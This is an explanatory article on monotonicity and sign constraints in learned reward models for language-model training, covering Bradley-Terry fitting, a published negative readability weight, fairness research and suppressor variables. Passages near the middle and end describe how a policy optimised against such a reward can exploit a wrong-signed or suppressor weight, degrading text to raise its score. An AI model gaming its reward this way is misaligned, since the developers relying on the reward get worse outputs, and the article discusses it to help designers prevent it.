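# Monotonicity and sign constraints in learned reward functions

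## How a learned reward can penalise what its designers asked for

In machine learning, a monotonicity constraint requires that a fitted function's output not fall when a chosen input rises and every other input stays the same. In a linear model, this is a sign constraint, which means the input's weight may not be negative (or may not be positive, if the input should lower the output). Statisticians have studied such constraints for decades, and common applications include loan decisions, admissions and recruitment.

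In language model training, the constraint applies to the reward model, a function that gives a response a single score. Developers use it to train another model, the policy, or to select among the policy's outputs. Reward designers usually want responses to have certain properties, or desiderata, such as readability or factual accuracy. But a reward model that learns from data can score a response lower for having more of one of them. Opinions differ on the remedy. Some would guarantee that more of any stated desideratum never lowers the score. Others would let the data determine the direction, arguing that an unexpected sign may carry information. Those who take a middle position would constrain only some desiderata, or discourage reversals without ruling them out.

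### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual raw material is a set of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt q a number, R(q, y), and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts the gap between two such numbers into a probability:

P(a beats b | q) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

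The function σ, the sigmoid or logistic function, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

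Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of log(1 + e^(R(loser) − R(winner))), which shrinks as the winner's reward rises relative to the loser's, and training lowers the total. The formula is old but still common, and two 2026 papers on reward design, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *CDRRM*, start from it.

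So far R could be any function, but it is most often a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. *CDRRM* describes this kind of model as an opaque black box. The comparisons record which response won but not why, and nobody can inspect the model to find out how much readability counts.

The alternative is to build R from named parts. A judge, here a language model, gives the response a criterion score for each desideratum, and the reward is a weighted sum:

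R(q, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a weighted sum of scores as the simple form of a rubric reward, a reward that starts from a written list of criteria. Developers can set the weights by hand or learn them from comparisons by putting the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is an ordinary logistic regression in which the inputs are the differences between the two responses' scores and the fitted coefficients are the weights. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) fitted weights for 89 criteria in *From Constitutions to Control*. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted weights for 87 in *JudgeProfile*, using judgements of which response had more of each attribute instead of separate scores.

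This procedure does not require weights to be positive. The regression gives each weight whichever sign makes the recorded choices more probable, given all the other weights. Theoretical accounts sometimes assume that weights are non-negative. For example, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) writes its idealised reward with weights wₖ ≥ 0, each representing the importance of one quality in the comparison at hand. This reasonably describes an annotator who values every quality on the list, but an ordinary regression does not enforce the condition unless someone adds it as a constraint.

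### What monotonicity requires

For a formal definition, split the inputs of a function f into two groups. Let x hold the criterion scores whose direction the designers have fixed, and let z hold everything else. Then f is monotone in x if

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′, for every value of z

where x ≤ x′ means that no score in x′ is lower than its counterpart in x. When z is not empty, the name for this is partial monotonicity. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, illustrate a violation with university admissions: a model selects student X over student Y, although Y has the higher score and the two are identical in all other respects.

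The condition that z stays the same matters because two real responses almost never differ in only one score. A more readable answer may also be less detailed, and a perfectly monotone reward can rank it lower if the lost detail outweighs the gain in readability. The constraint determines the ranking of two responses only when one scores at least as high as the other on every measure. If one is more readable and the other more accurate, the ranking depends on the relative size of the weights.

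The inequality is also weak, so a reward that gives readability zero weight is still monotone in readability. The constraint rules out a penalty for meeting a criterion but does not guarantee any credit for it.

A smooth function f is monotone in x if and only if its slope with respect to each score in x is at least zero everywhere. In a linear model, raising one score sᵢ by d while holding the rest fixed changes the reward by wᵢd, whatever the starting scores. The slope is therefore wᵢ everywhere, and the model is monotone in that criterion exactly when wᵢ ≥ 0. Because σ is increasing, the predicted chance of winning a comparison moves in the same direction as the reward. The slope of a curved function can be positive in one region and negative in another, so checking its sign at one point is not enough.

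In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) also use the word "monotonicity", but for how fitted scores respond to training data. A method is monotone in their sense if adding a comparison in which response a beat response b raises the fitted score of a relative to that of b. They prove that a broad class of methods has this property under mild conditions, although the score of a alone can fall. Their result covers linear rewards with a suitable penalty on large weights, whatever the signs of those weights, so a reward learned this way can still penalise readability.

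### Why the constraint needs scored criteria

The definition assumes that inputs can be ordered, so that x ≤ x′ has a meaning. Even lists of numbers can be ordered in more than one way, as *MonoNet* (2019), a paper on monotone neural networks, points out before choosing one. Raw text has no natural order that makes one paragraph "less than or equal to" another, so a reward model that reads only text has no input in which it could be monotone. For the reward to be monotone in readability, someone first has to supply a number that stands for readability.

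A developer can still usefully test such a model by rewriting a response in plainer language and checking whether the reward goes up. But the rewrite will usually change the length, the vocabulary and perhaps the content as well as the readability, so the test doesn't hold the other inputs fixed. And no finite set of rewrites covers all the text a policy might produce.

Criterion scores make it possible to require that the reward never falls when one score rises and the others stay the same. However, this constraint applies to the scores, including any errors in them. If the judge mistakes short words for readability, using shorter words to raise the readability score will never lower the reward, as long as the other scores don't change.

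The scale also has to run in one direction. Gaebler and colleagues required that a higher score on each criterion in their rubric consistently indicate more of the behaviour. They therefore scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate criteria, because on a single scale from harsh to soft the best point lies somewhere in the middle, and neither a positive nor a negative weight would be right. For some attributes, the designers may have no direction to specify. Cao and colleagues found that verbosity was positively associated with the preferred response in one public dataset, Nectar, and negatively associated with it in another, PPE Best-of-K. This makes length a poor candidate for a constraint, at least without further thought about the use, while readability looks much safer.

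### Readability at −0.120

The model proposed in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an apparently safe criterion can go wrong. It builds a reward from simple questions about a response, such as whether it is easy to read or factually correct. The judges it used are long out of date, but the design is still in use. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) reused it with GPT-4 as the judge, and the reward models of 2026, with their 80-odd criteria, have a similar design.

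A language model rated each response from 1 to 10 on 13 criteria, and the researchers added the response's length as a fourteenth input. They rescaled every input to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data, so one unit of any input is one standard deviation. They then fitted a logistic regression to pairs of responses, with a penalty on large weights, and chose the penalty's form and strength by cross-validation. They did all this twice, rating the responses once with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and once with Flan-T5-XL, a much weaker open model with 3 billion parameters. The weights below come from a sample of 20,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant.

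| Criterion | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 10 means | Weight, GPT-3.5 as judge | Weight, Flan-T5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to context | fails to consider it | takes it into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Enough detail | too little detail | very detailed | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | egregiously incorrect | fully correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Bias | very biased | not biased at all | 0.086 | 0.178 |
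| Ease of understanding | very difficult | very easy | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Specificity | too vague | very specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Excess length | too long | not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Length in tokens | (a count, no rating) | (a count, no rating) | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Helpfulness | not helpful | very helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Grasp of intent | failure of understanding | perfect understanding | −0.008 | 0.024 |
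| Repetition | very repetitive | not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Attention to individual preferences | fails to consider them | takes them into account | −0.056 | −0.042 |
| Relevance | off-topic | very relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Readability | very difficult to read | very easy to read | 0.184 | −0.120 |

Every rating scale runs from worst to best, even for criteria that name a fault, such as bias, where 10 means "not biased at all". A designer who wrote these scales would expect all 13 weights to be positive. But the Flan-T5 version has three negative weights, on readability, relevance and attention to individual preferences, and the GPT-3.5 version has two, both small.

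Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two responses with identical scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one becomes a standard deviation more readable and its other scores stay the same, its reward in the Flan-T5 version falls by 0.120, and its predicted chance of winning drops to σ(−0.120), or about 47%. In the GPT-3.5 version, the same improvement raises its chance to about 54.6%. The Flan-T5 version penalises relevance and individual preferences less: a one-standard-deviation increase in either score lowers the chance of winning to roughly 48.6% and 49%, respectively. About half a standard deviation more detail would offset the readability penalty in that version.

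Three percentage points is a modest effect on a single comparison, but its direction is a concern. Other things equal, using this reward to select or train outputs favours text that is harder to read.

Both versions were trained on the same dataset, with the same criteria and question wording, and only the judge changed. Readability went from the fourth-largest weight to the lowest, and both readability and relevance changed sign. The sign therefore depends at least as much on how the judge scores responses as on what people want, so a negative weight on readability does not show that the annotators disliked readable answers. Go and colleagues describe the ordering of the weights under the two judges as generally consistent apart from a few criteria. That is fair for detail and factuality, but readability is a large exception.

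Awkward wording might explain part of the pattern. The question about individual preferences was whether the reply fails to consider them, but a score of 10 meant that it does consider them, so a weak judge could easily read the scale backwards. However, the question about context was inverted in the same way and received the largest positive weight in the Flan-T5 version, and the questions about readability and relevance were not inverted.

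A likelier cause is overlap between the criteria, which Go and colleagues report were mostly positively correlated. Correlated inputs can produce negative weights on qualities that nobody dislikes. Readability and ease of understanding may be an example. The prompt defined readability as easy to read and not too technical, so the two are near-synonyms, but the table gives readability a weight of −0.120 under Flan-T5 and ease of understanding +0.124. If a rewrite raises both by one standard deviation, the two effects cancel almost exactly. The full penalty applies only when a response becomes more readable without becoming easier to understand. Such responses are presumably rare in the training data, but a policy trained to score well might still find them.

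The published table also has no standard errors, so readers cannot tell which of the negative weights differ reliably from zero. With a sample of this size, the standard error on each weight is probably a few hundredths, and correlation among the criteria makes it larger. If that rough estimate is right, the −0.120 for readability is statistically significant, the −0.008 for grasp of intent is indistinguishable from zero, and the weights around −0.05 may or may not be significant.

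The problem can still occur with better judges. Gaebler and colleagues gave three newer open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, the full text of the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Each model ranked candidate responses by how well they accorded with the constitution, and separately scored the same responses on the 89 criteria. The researchers then fitted the weights with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the habit of bending a judgement towards what the user wants to hear, but sycophancy had a positive weight in the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings. Its weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

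Here a fault received a positive weight, whereas in the Flan-T5 model a merit received a negative one. Both signs are wrong, but the causes may differ. Gaebler and colleagues treat the positive weight as a bias in the rankings themselves, in line with earlier findings that preference data favour sycophantic answers. The readability weight looks more like a by-product of overlapping scores. A weight's value alone does not show which cause produced the wrong sign.

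## The case for guaranteeing the direction

A fitted function satisfies a hard constraint at every possible input, so designers can prevent a weight from having the wrong sign without finding out what would cause it. If they are sure that readability should never count against a response, they can restrict the fit to functions in which it never does.

The argument for guaranteeing the direction has two main sources. Research on fairness in automated decisions treats the constraint as a duty to each person a model scores. In reward learning, knowing the signs in advance lets a learner outperform the expert it watches.

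### A duty in each individual case

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, consider models whose scores determine a benefit, such as a scholarship or a credit rating. They start from social norms such as "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". These norms are deontological, meaning that they are rules about how to act. Most earlier work on fairness in machine learning was consequentialist, meaning that it judged actions by their results, because it compared average outcomes between groups. Wang and Gupta's rule applies to each applicant separately. Someone with better grades than another applicant and an otherwise identical record must not receive a lower score. Formally, this is partial monotonicity, with grades in place of a criterion score.

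A model can follow the rule on average and still break it badly in individual cases. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team whose male and female candidates have the same distribution of heights. The team accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. Both sexes have the same acceptance rate, yet the team rejects every short man while accepting women of the same height, and rejects every tall woman while accepting men of the same height. A reward model can have a similar flaw. It may give more readable responses a higher reward on average but lower the reward for one kind of response, perhaps answers to technical questions, as readability increases.

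Cole and Williamson (2019) arrived at the same constraint independently in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, by considering when people have grounds for resentment. They argue that people do if they would have done better by scoring worse, as when a bank rejects a loan applicant for asking to borrow less. They also show that a goal designers add on purpose can cause such reversals. In a synthetic example, the chance of success rose steadily with a test score, but the classifier was trained with a penalty for accepting two groups at different rates. It gave everyone with a score between 0.9 and 4.0 a worse chance than someone with exactly 0.9. A monotone classifier brought the groups' acceptance rates just as close together without the reversal.

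### Law students, borrowers and school projects

Wang and Gupta's main experiment uses records of 27,234 American law students to predict whether a student will pass the bar exam. The only two inputs are the student's undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Even on this seemingly easy problem, with 19,064 training examples, the neural network they trained rated some students lower for having better grades or LSAT scores. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had the same problem.

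The researchers also trained an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the two results. Without constraints, it also penalised some higher grade averages. They then required both curves never to fall, using software built for lattice models, and this removed every reversal.

| Model | Monotonicity constraints | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 2 | 94.90% | 94.97% |
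| Additive model | none | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| Neural network | none | 94.97% | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | none | 95.04% | 94.80% |

Wang and Gupta attribute the reversals to sparse data. Students cluster in some combinations of grades and LSAT scores and are rare in others, where a flexible model can fit noise. They add that clean data can also produce a reversal. If one large university gave every student a 2.7, that average would partly indicate attendance there, and a model might learn to score it above a 3.0. This would violate the duty even though the model fit the data correctly.

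The constrained model has the highest test accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the constraint does not reduce accuracy. In the full dataset 94.86% of students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would do about as well as any of the four. The accuracy gap between the two additive models is about four students in a test set of roughly 5,400. The experiment does show that reversals can arise even with two inputs and thousands of examples, and that nobody would notice them from the accuracy figures.

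A second experiment used models to predict which of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users would default. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind on their payments, and their default rates were erratic. The unconstrained additive model fit this noise and predicted fewer defaults for people five or six months behind than for people two or three months behind. A monotonicity constraint on repayment status removed this reversal. With two inputs, the constraint barely changed test accuracy (81.55% to 81.60%). With all 24 inputs and constraints on the six repayment features, accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%.

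Wang and Gupta attribute that fall to the randomness of the sample, since training accuracy hardly changed. This is doubtful if both models were tested on the same 6,000 users. The gap is about 70 users, and the models would have to disagree on about 1,200 of the 6,000 for chance to produce a gap that size within two standard errors. The result therefore hints that the constraint does reduce accuracy slightly.

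The third experiment applies the other norm, favouring the less fortunate, to 619,327 proposals that teachers posted on DonorsChoose.org, a site where donors fund school projects. The models predict which proposals the site labelled "exciting". With two inputs, the unconstrained model scored schools at the second-highest poverty level below somewhat richer schools, and projects that reached 30 to 100 students above those that reached more than 100. The constraint rules out both orderings. With all 28 inputs, the AUC (the probability that a model scores a random exciting project above a random unexciting one) was 0.746 with and without the constraint. The largest amount by which a richer group's average approval rate exceeded a poorer group's fell from 0.0075 to 0.0026 with the constraint. Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity limits such gaps between groups but does not rule them out.

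They concede that the constraint can lower accuracy when the training and test data share a bias. In their illustration, a model learns to score résumés from past ratings, and age discrimination has lowered the ratings of candidates with long experience. A model that may not penalise experience will depart from those ratings, so it will appear less accurate on a test set that contains the same discrimination. Reward models have the same problem because developers usually test them on comparisons held back from the training data, with the same annotators and the same judge. A constraint that corrects a shared error will therefore lower measured accuracy. Cole and Williamson compared monotone and unconstrained neural networks on law school, criminal justice and credit data, and mostly found accuracy similar or slightly lower with the constraint.

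### Learning against the worst non-negative weights

In the fairness experiments, the constraint prevents a harm, usually with little downside. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) shows that knowing the signs can also improve the learned policy.

In Syed and Schapire's setting, an apprentice watches an expert act, for example by driving a car, but does not know the reward for the expert's behaviour. Each situation has k measurable features, such as the car's speed, and the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, just as a total score can be a weighted sum of criterion scores. The weights are unknown, but they are assumed to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Fixing the total only sets the scale, whereas requiring non-negative weights assumes that the designers know which way each feature counts and have coded it so that higher is better.

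Write μᵢ(π) for the total amount of feature i that a policy π can expect to collect over time, with later moments counting for less. The value of the policy is then w₁μ₁(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π). Since the apprentice doesn't know the weights, Syed and Schapire have it prepare for the worst ones:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of Σᵢ wᵢ [μᵢ(ψ) − μᵢ(E)]

Here E is the expert's policy and ψ is a mixed policy, which picks one fixed policy at random at the start and then follows it. The formula describes a game in which the learner chooses ψ to do as well as possible relative to the expert, while an opponent chooses the weights to make it do as badly as possible. Because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the sum is a weighted average of the learner's margins over the expert on the k features. The opponent minimizes this average by putting all the weight on the smallest margin, so the learner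 tries to make its smallest margin as large as possible.

The game value v* is never negative. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the value stays the same if the opponent moves first. If the opponent announces the weights first, the learner faces an ordinary problem with a known reward and can choose the best policy for it, which does at least as well as the expert under those weights. This holds for any weights, so v* ≥ 0, and the best mixed policy is at least as good as the expert under the true weights, whatever they are.

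If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is above zero, and the learner is sure to do better than the expert without discovering the weights. An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng could not guarantee this because it made the learner's feature totals match the expert's. The learner did almost as well as the expert but, as Syed and Schapire point out, not much better.

Their own algorithm finds the mixed policy by repetition:

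1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the current weights.
3. Estimate how much of each feature that policy collects, and compare the totals with the expert's.
4. Shrink every weight by a factor that depends on this comparison, with the largest cuts for the features on which the policy does best against the expert. After rescaling, the features on which it lags count for more.
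5. Return to step 2. After T rounds, output a mixture that gives each of the T policies the same probability.

With enough rounds and enough examples of the expert's behaviour, the mixture's value is very likely to be at least the expert's value plus v*, minus a small error that the user chooses. The number of rounds required grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

The method also works without an expert. Setting the expert's feature totals to zero makes the learner maximise its own smallest feature total, so the signs alone are enough to define a cautious but sensible objective.

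Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simulated car on a three-lane highway with random traffic. The three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
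| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, watching the fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, watching the fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, watching the bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, watching the bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

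The apprentice of the bad expert learned to drive well from demonstrations of bad driving, and it performed the same as the learner with no expert, so nearly all the useful information came from the signs. The fast expert already drove at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could beat it on those two features and the game value was zero. The theory guaranteed only that its apprentice would be no worse, but the apprentice also had fewer collisions. This is a toy problem with three features, which the simulator measures exactly and whose directions nobody would dispute.

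Syed and Schapire also explain what happens when a designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad. The designer can enter it twice, once as it is and once multiplied by −1, so that non-negative weights can represent either direction. But if the learner exceeds the expert by some margin on the original feature, it falls short by the same margin on the negated copy, and the opponent can put all the weight there. The smallest margin can never be above zero, so the game value is zero. If every feature appears in both forms, the learner can do no better than match the expert on all of them, as Abbeel and Ng's method does. The guaranteed gain therefore comes entirely from knowing the signs, and a single feature of unknown direction is enough to remove it.

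Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that preparing for the worst case makes policies too conservative, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They tested a later method by Syed and colleagues on a small grid where the demonstration avoided red cells but didn't show how bad they were. The learner avoided every red cell, but because it also tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals, it moved partly at random and did not always finish quickly. Brown and colleagues prefer to balance average performance across plausible rewards against performance in the worst few percent of them. They object to pessimism about the size of the weights, so a designer could accept their objection and still keep every weight non-negative, for example by fitting non-negative weights to comparisons, which involves no opponent.

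### Where the data are thin

Wang and Gupta point out that the effect of a monotonicity constraint does not depend on the distribution of the data. A hard constraint holds at every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set, whereas measured accuracy may not carry over to new cases. This guarantee matters more for a reward than for an admissions model, because policy training searches for responses that score highly.

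Policy optimisation tends to move outside the region that the preference comparisons cover. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that an optimised policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, where a reward that is accurate on average can have large errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes the error as depending on the policy, because optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

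Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more comparisons of the same kind do not necessarily solve the problem. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best one for a later policy's. They retrained the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons that resembled the current policy's output. In a summarisation task with a small model, Pythia 1B, three such stages raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Errors away from the original data evidently matter, but reweighting reduces them only on average, whereas a hard constraint excludes one kind of error completely.

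Go and colleagues found a readability weight of −0.120, which rewards less readable text. The weight has little effect on a typical comparison, but a linear reward applies it at any distance from the data. A policy that made its text three standard deviations less readable, with the other scores unchanged, would gain 0.36 in reward, giving the new text a predicted 59% chance of beating the original. Annotators would rarely have seen such a pair, so their comparisons could do little to correct the error, but constraining the weight to be non-negative would rule out the gain.

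Results from ordinary regression also suggest that directions are most useful when data are scarce. In *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) simulated problems with 20 inputs whose true weights were all positive. Their method, which pulls the weights towards one another, predicted best in small samples, followed closely by a regression with non-negative weights. With large samples, methods that ignored the directions caught up. In Tetris, where they knew the direction of all eight features, their method averaged more than 1,000 cleared lines after only three training examples. A version that only required non-negative weights needed considerably more examples, so a hard constraint was not the most efficient way to use the known directions.

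All of this assumes the directions are right. When Lichtenberg and Şimşek drew the true weights evenly from −1 to 1, so that about half of the assumed signs were wrong, the sign-constrained regression did considerably worse than methods with no information about direction. The direction also has to hold over the whole range a policy might reach. Designers may be sure that more detail improves a typical answer but much less sure about an answer ten times as detailed. If they are wrong in a region without data, nothing will correct the error.

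The argument also depends on the criterion score still measuring the quality it is meant to measure when a policy discovers unusual answers. A judge that rates ordinary answers well may misjudge these, and the constraint applies to the score even where it is wrong. Wang and Gupta add that designers must identify and constrain all the relevant inputs. A reward that is barred from penalising readability directly can still penalise it through an unconstrained input that tends to rise with it, such as the share of short words.

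## The case for letting the data decide the direction

When a regression's inputs overlap or contain errors, the best prediction may require a negative weight on an input that measures a good quality, and forcing that weight up to zero makes the prediction worse. In reward modelling, people mostly leave the signs unconstrained by default and don't defend the choice in print. The published arguments for it come mainly from statistics and economics.

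### Two good criteria, one negative weight

Suppose annotators give each response an overall rating and a judge scores it on two criteria. All three numbers have mean 0 and variance 1. The criteria correlate at r₁₂ = 0.8 with each other, and at r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.4 with the rating, so responses that do well on either criterion tend to get higher ratings. Least squares, which minimises the average squared error of the prediction, gives these weights:

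w₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.78

w₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ −0.22

The second weight is negative even though all three correlations are positive. If the second criterion predicted ratings only through its overlap with the first, its correlation with the rating would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The actual correlation is 0.40, so among responses with the same first score, those with a higher second score have slightly lower ratings on average.

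The second criterion can have a negative weight and still predict higher ratings on its own. A response that scores one standard deviation higher on it scores 0.8 higher on the first criterion, on average, so its predicted rating is 0.8 × 0.78 − 0.22 ≈ 0.40 higher. However, allowing the negative weight improves accuracy only slightly. Both criteria together explain 37.8% of the variance in ratings. If a constraint holds the second weight at zero, only the first criterion is used, and it explains 36%.

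Allison (2022) shows in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* that when all three correlations are positive, the second weight is negative whenever r₁ × r₁₂ is greater than r₂. This tends to happen when two inputs overlap heavily and one predicts much better than the other. Allison, who teaches regression, had at first told a correspondent that positive correlations could not produce this effect. A reward model with dozens of similar criteria, all scored by one judge, probably has many pairs that meet the condition.

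### Correcting one score with another

Such a pattern can arise when one input removes error from another. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) traces the idea to Paul Horst, who noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve a prediction because it correlates with other predictors. Horst called such variables suppressors because they suppress irrelevant variation in the other predictors.

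*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example in which one input is a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s.

In a reward model, x₁ could be a helpfulness rating from a judge that gives extra credit for polished style, and x₂ a separate score for style. Suppose annotators care only about the actual help, s, and that help and polish are independent with equal variance. The helpfulness rating alone then explains half of the variance in the annotators' ratings, and adding the style score with a weight of −1 explains all of it. The negative weight removes the credit for polish included in the helpfulness rating, even though the annotators don't dislike polish.

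The weight on style can be negative even if annotators like polish. Suppose their rating is s + 0.5d, so that polish counts half as much as help. The best weights are then 1 on helpfulness and −0.5 on style, because the helpfulness rating counts polish as much as help. If a developer forbids negative weights to keep the reward from penalising style, the best remaining reward is 0.75 times the helpfulness rating, which still counts polish as much as help and so overweights style.

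*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need the patient's age to interpret a reading. The paper also derives the weights for two inputs that have correlated noise when only one carries any signal. For each unit of weight on the informative input, the best linear model gives the other a weight of −cσ₁/σ₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The sign of this weight depends only on whether the errors rise and fall together, not on what anyone values. A judge that overrates a response on one criterion probably overrates it on others too, which would make c positive and the weight negative.

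Reward models mix up qualities in this way, and not always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was the concise one but only 56.2% when it was the verbose one. A DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, at 49.5% when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose.

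Suppose designers list conciseness as a desirable quality and combine it with one of these two scores, while annotators care mainly about correctness. Correcting the DeBERTa score requires rewarding conciseness, while correcting the AllenAI score requires penalizing it. A rule that conciseness may never lower the reward would allow only the first correction.

*CoLD* (2025) makes a correction of this kind with a sign fixed in advance. It takes an existing model's score for each step of a mathematical solution and subtracts α times the step's length, with α > 0. A second component learns subtler effects of a verbose style. The length penalty helps if the existing model overrates long steps, but it would make the scores worse if the model underrates them.

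Such corrections would be unnecessary if judges kept the qualities separate. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. The separation worked in simpler cases, but the model missed subtle differences between better and worse answers in mathematics and code.

### When a policy changes one score alone

A weight that is right for predicting existing responses can still give a policy the wrong incentive. In the reward with weights of 1 on helpfulness and −0.5 on style, adding one unit of polish raises both scores by one and the reward by 0.5, which matches the value annotators place on it. The negative weight works here because polish affects both scores, as it did in the training data.

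But the policy may learn to lower the style score without affecting the helpfulness rating, perhaps by removing headings that affect only the style score. The reward then rises by 0.5 for every unit of style lost, even though the answer is no more helpful and annotators who like polish would rate it lower. In the training data, a less polished response with the same helpfulness rating had to contain more actual help, but the policy doesn't have to preserve that relationship.

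Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about people who use a model to decide what to change. Altering a suppressor can change the model's output without changing the real outcome, so they consider it irresponsible to follow a model's advice to alter one as a way to improve the outcome. Their examples come from lending and medicine, but in reward learning a policy is rewarded for raising the model's output, whether or not the real outcome improves.

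Ludlow and Klein (2014), in *Suppressor Variables*, distinguish variables that researchers test as suppressors from those they find acting as suppressors. A developer who knows that a judge overrates polish, and adds a style score to correct for it, has a reason to expect a negative weight on that score and can check during policy training whether the judge's score and the style score still move together. A negative weight that appears unexpectedly among 80 criteria has no such justification.

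Allowing negative weights may not help much. Go and colleagues dropped four of the 14 inputs from the Flan-T5 version of their reward, including all three with negative weights. The responses selected by the reduced reward beat randomly chosen ones 73.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the full set, a difference well within the margin of error.

### An unexpected sign as a warning

Leaving signs unconstrained also helps developers find mistakes. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, writes that economists could consider a wrong sign "a blessing, not a disaster", because it shows that something in the analysis needs work. Kennedy treats the sign as a test of the whole model, so a researcher who finds a coefficient significantly on the wrong side of zero should reject the specification and look for the fault. The test does not identify the fault, so Kennedy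 lists 40 examples of what it might be.

Many unexpected signs involve a missing variable. In one study, women who smoked were more likely than non-smokers to be alive 20 years later. The smokers were mostly younger, and adding age to the model explained the difference. When a linear reward is used to compare two responses to the same prompt, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so the missing variable has to be a property of the responses. For example, annotators may value technical precision when no criterion measures it. If precise answers tend to be harder to read, readability can get a negative weight.

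*Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity* argues that wrong signs come from omitted variables of this kind, not from correlation among the included ones, so dropping one of two overlapping criteria is not a valid remedy. Kennedy does count overlap as a cause, because it makes estimates so imprecise that a wrong sign can arise by chance. The two views are compatible. If ratings were a sum of the two criteria in the earlier example, with non-negative weights and unrelated noise, the second correlation could fall below 0.48 only by chance. A correlation of 0.40 in a very large sample would therefore show that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

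A coefficient can be positive even when the model is wrong. Masten and Poirier show in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that, by some measures, omitted variables can reverse a coefficient's sign much more easily than they can reduce the coefficient to exactly zero.

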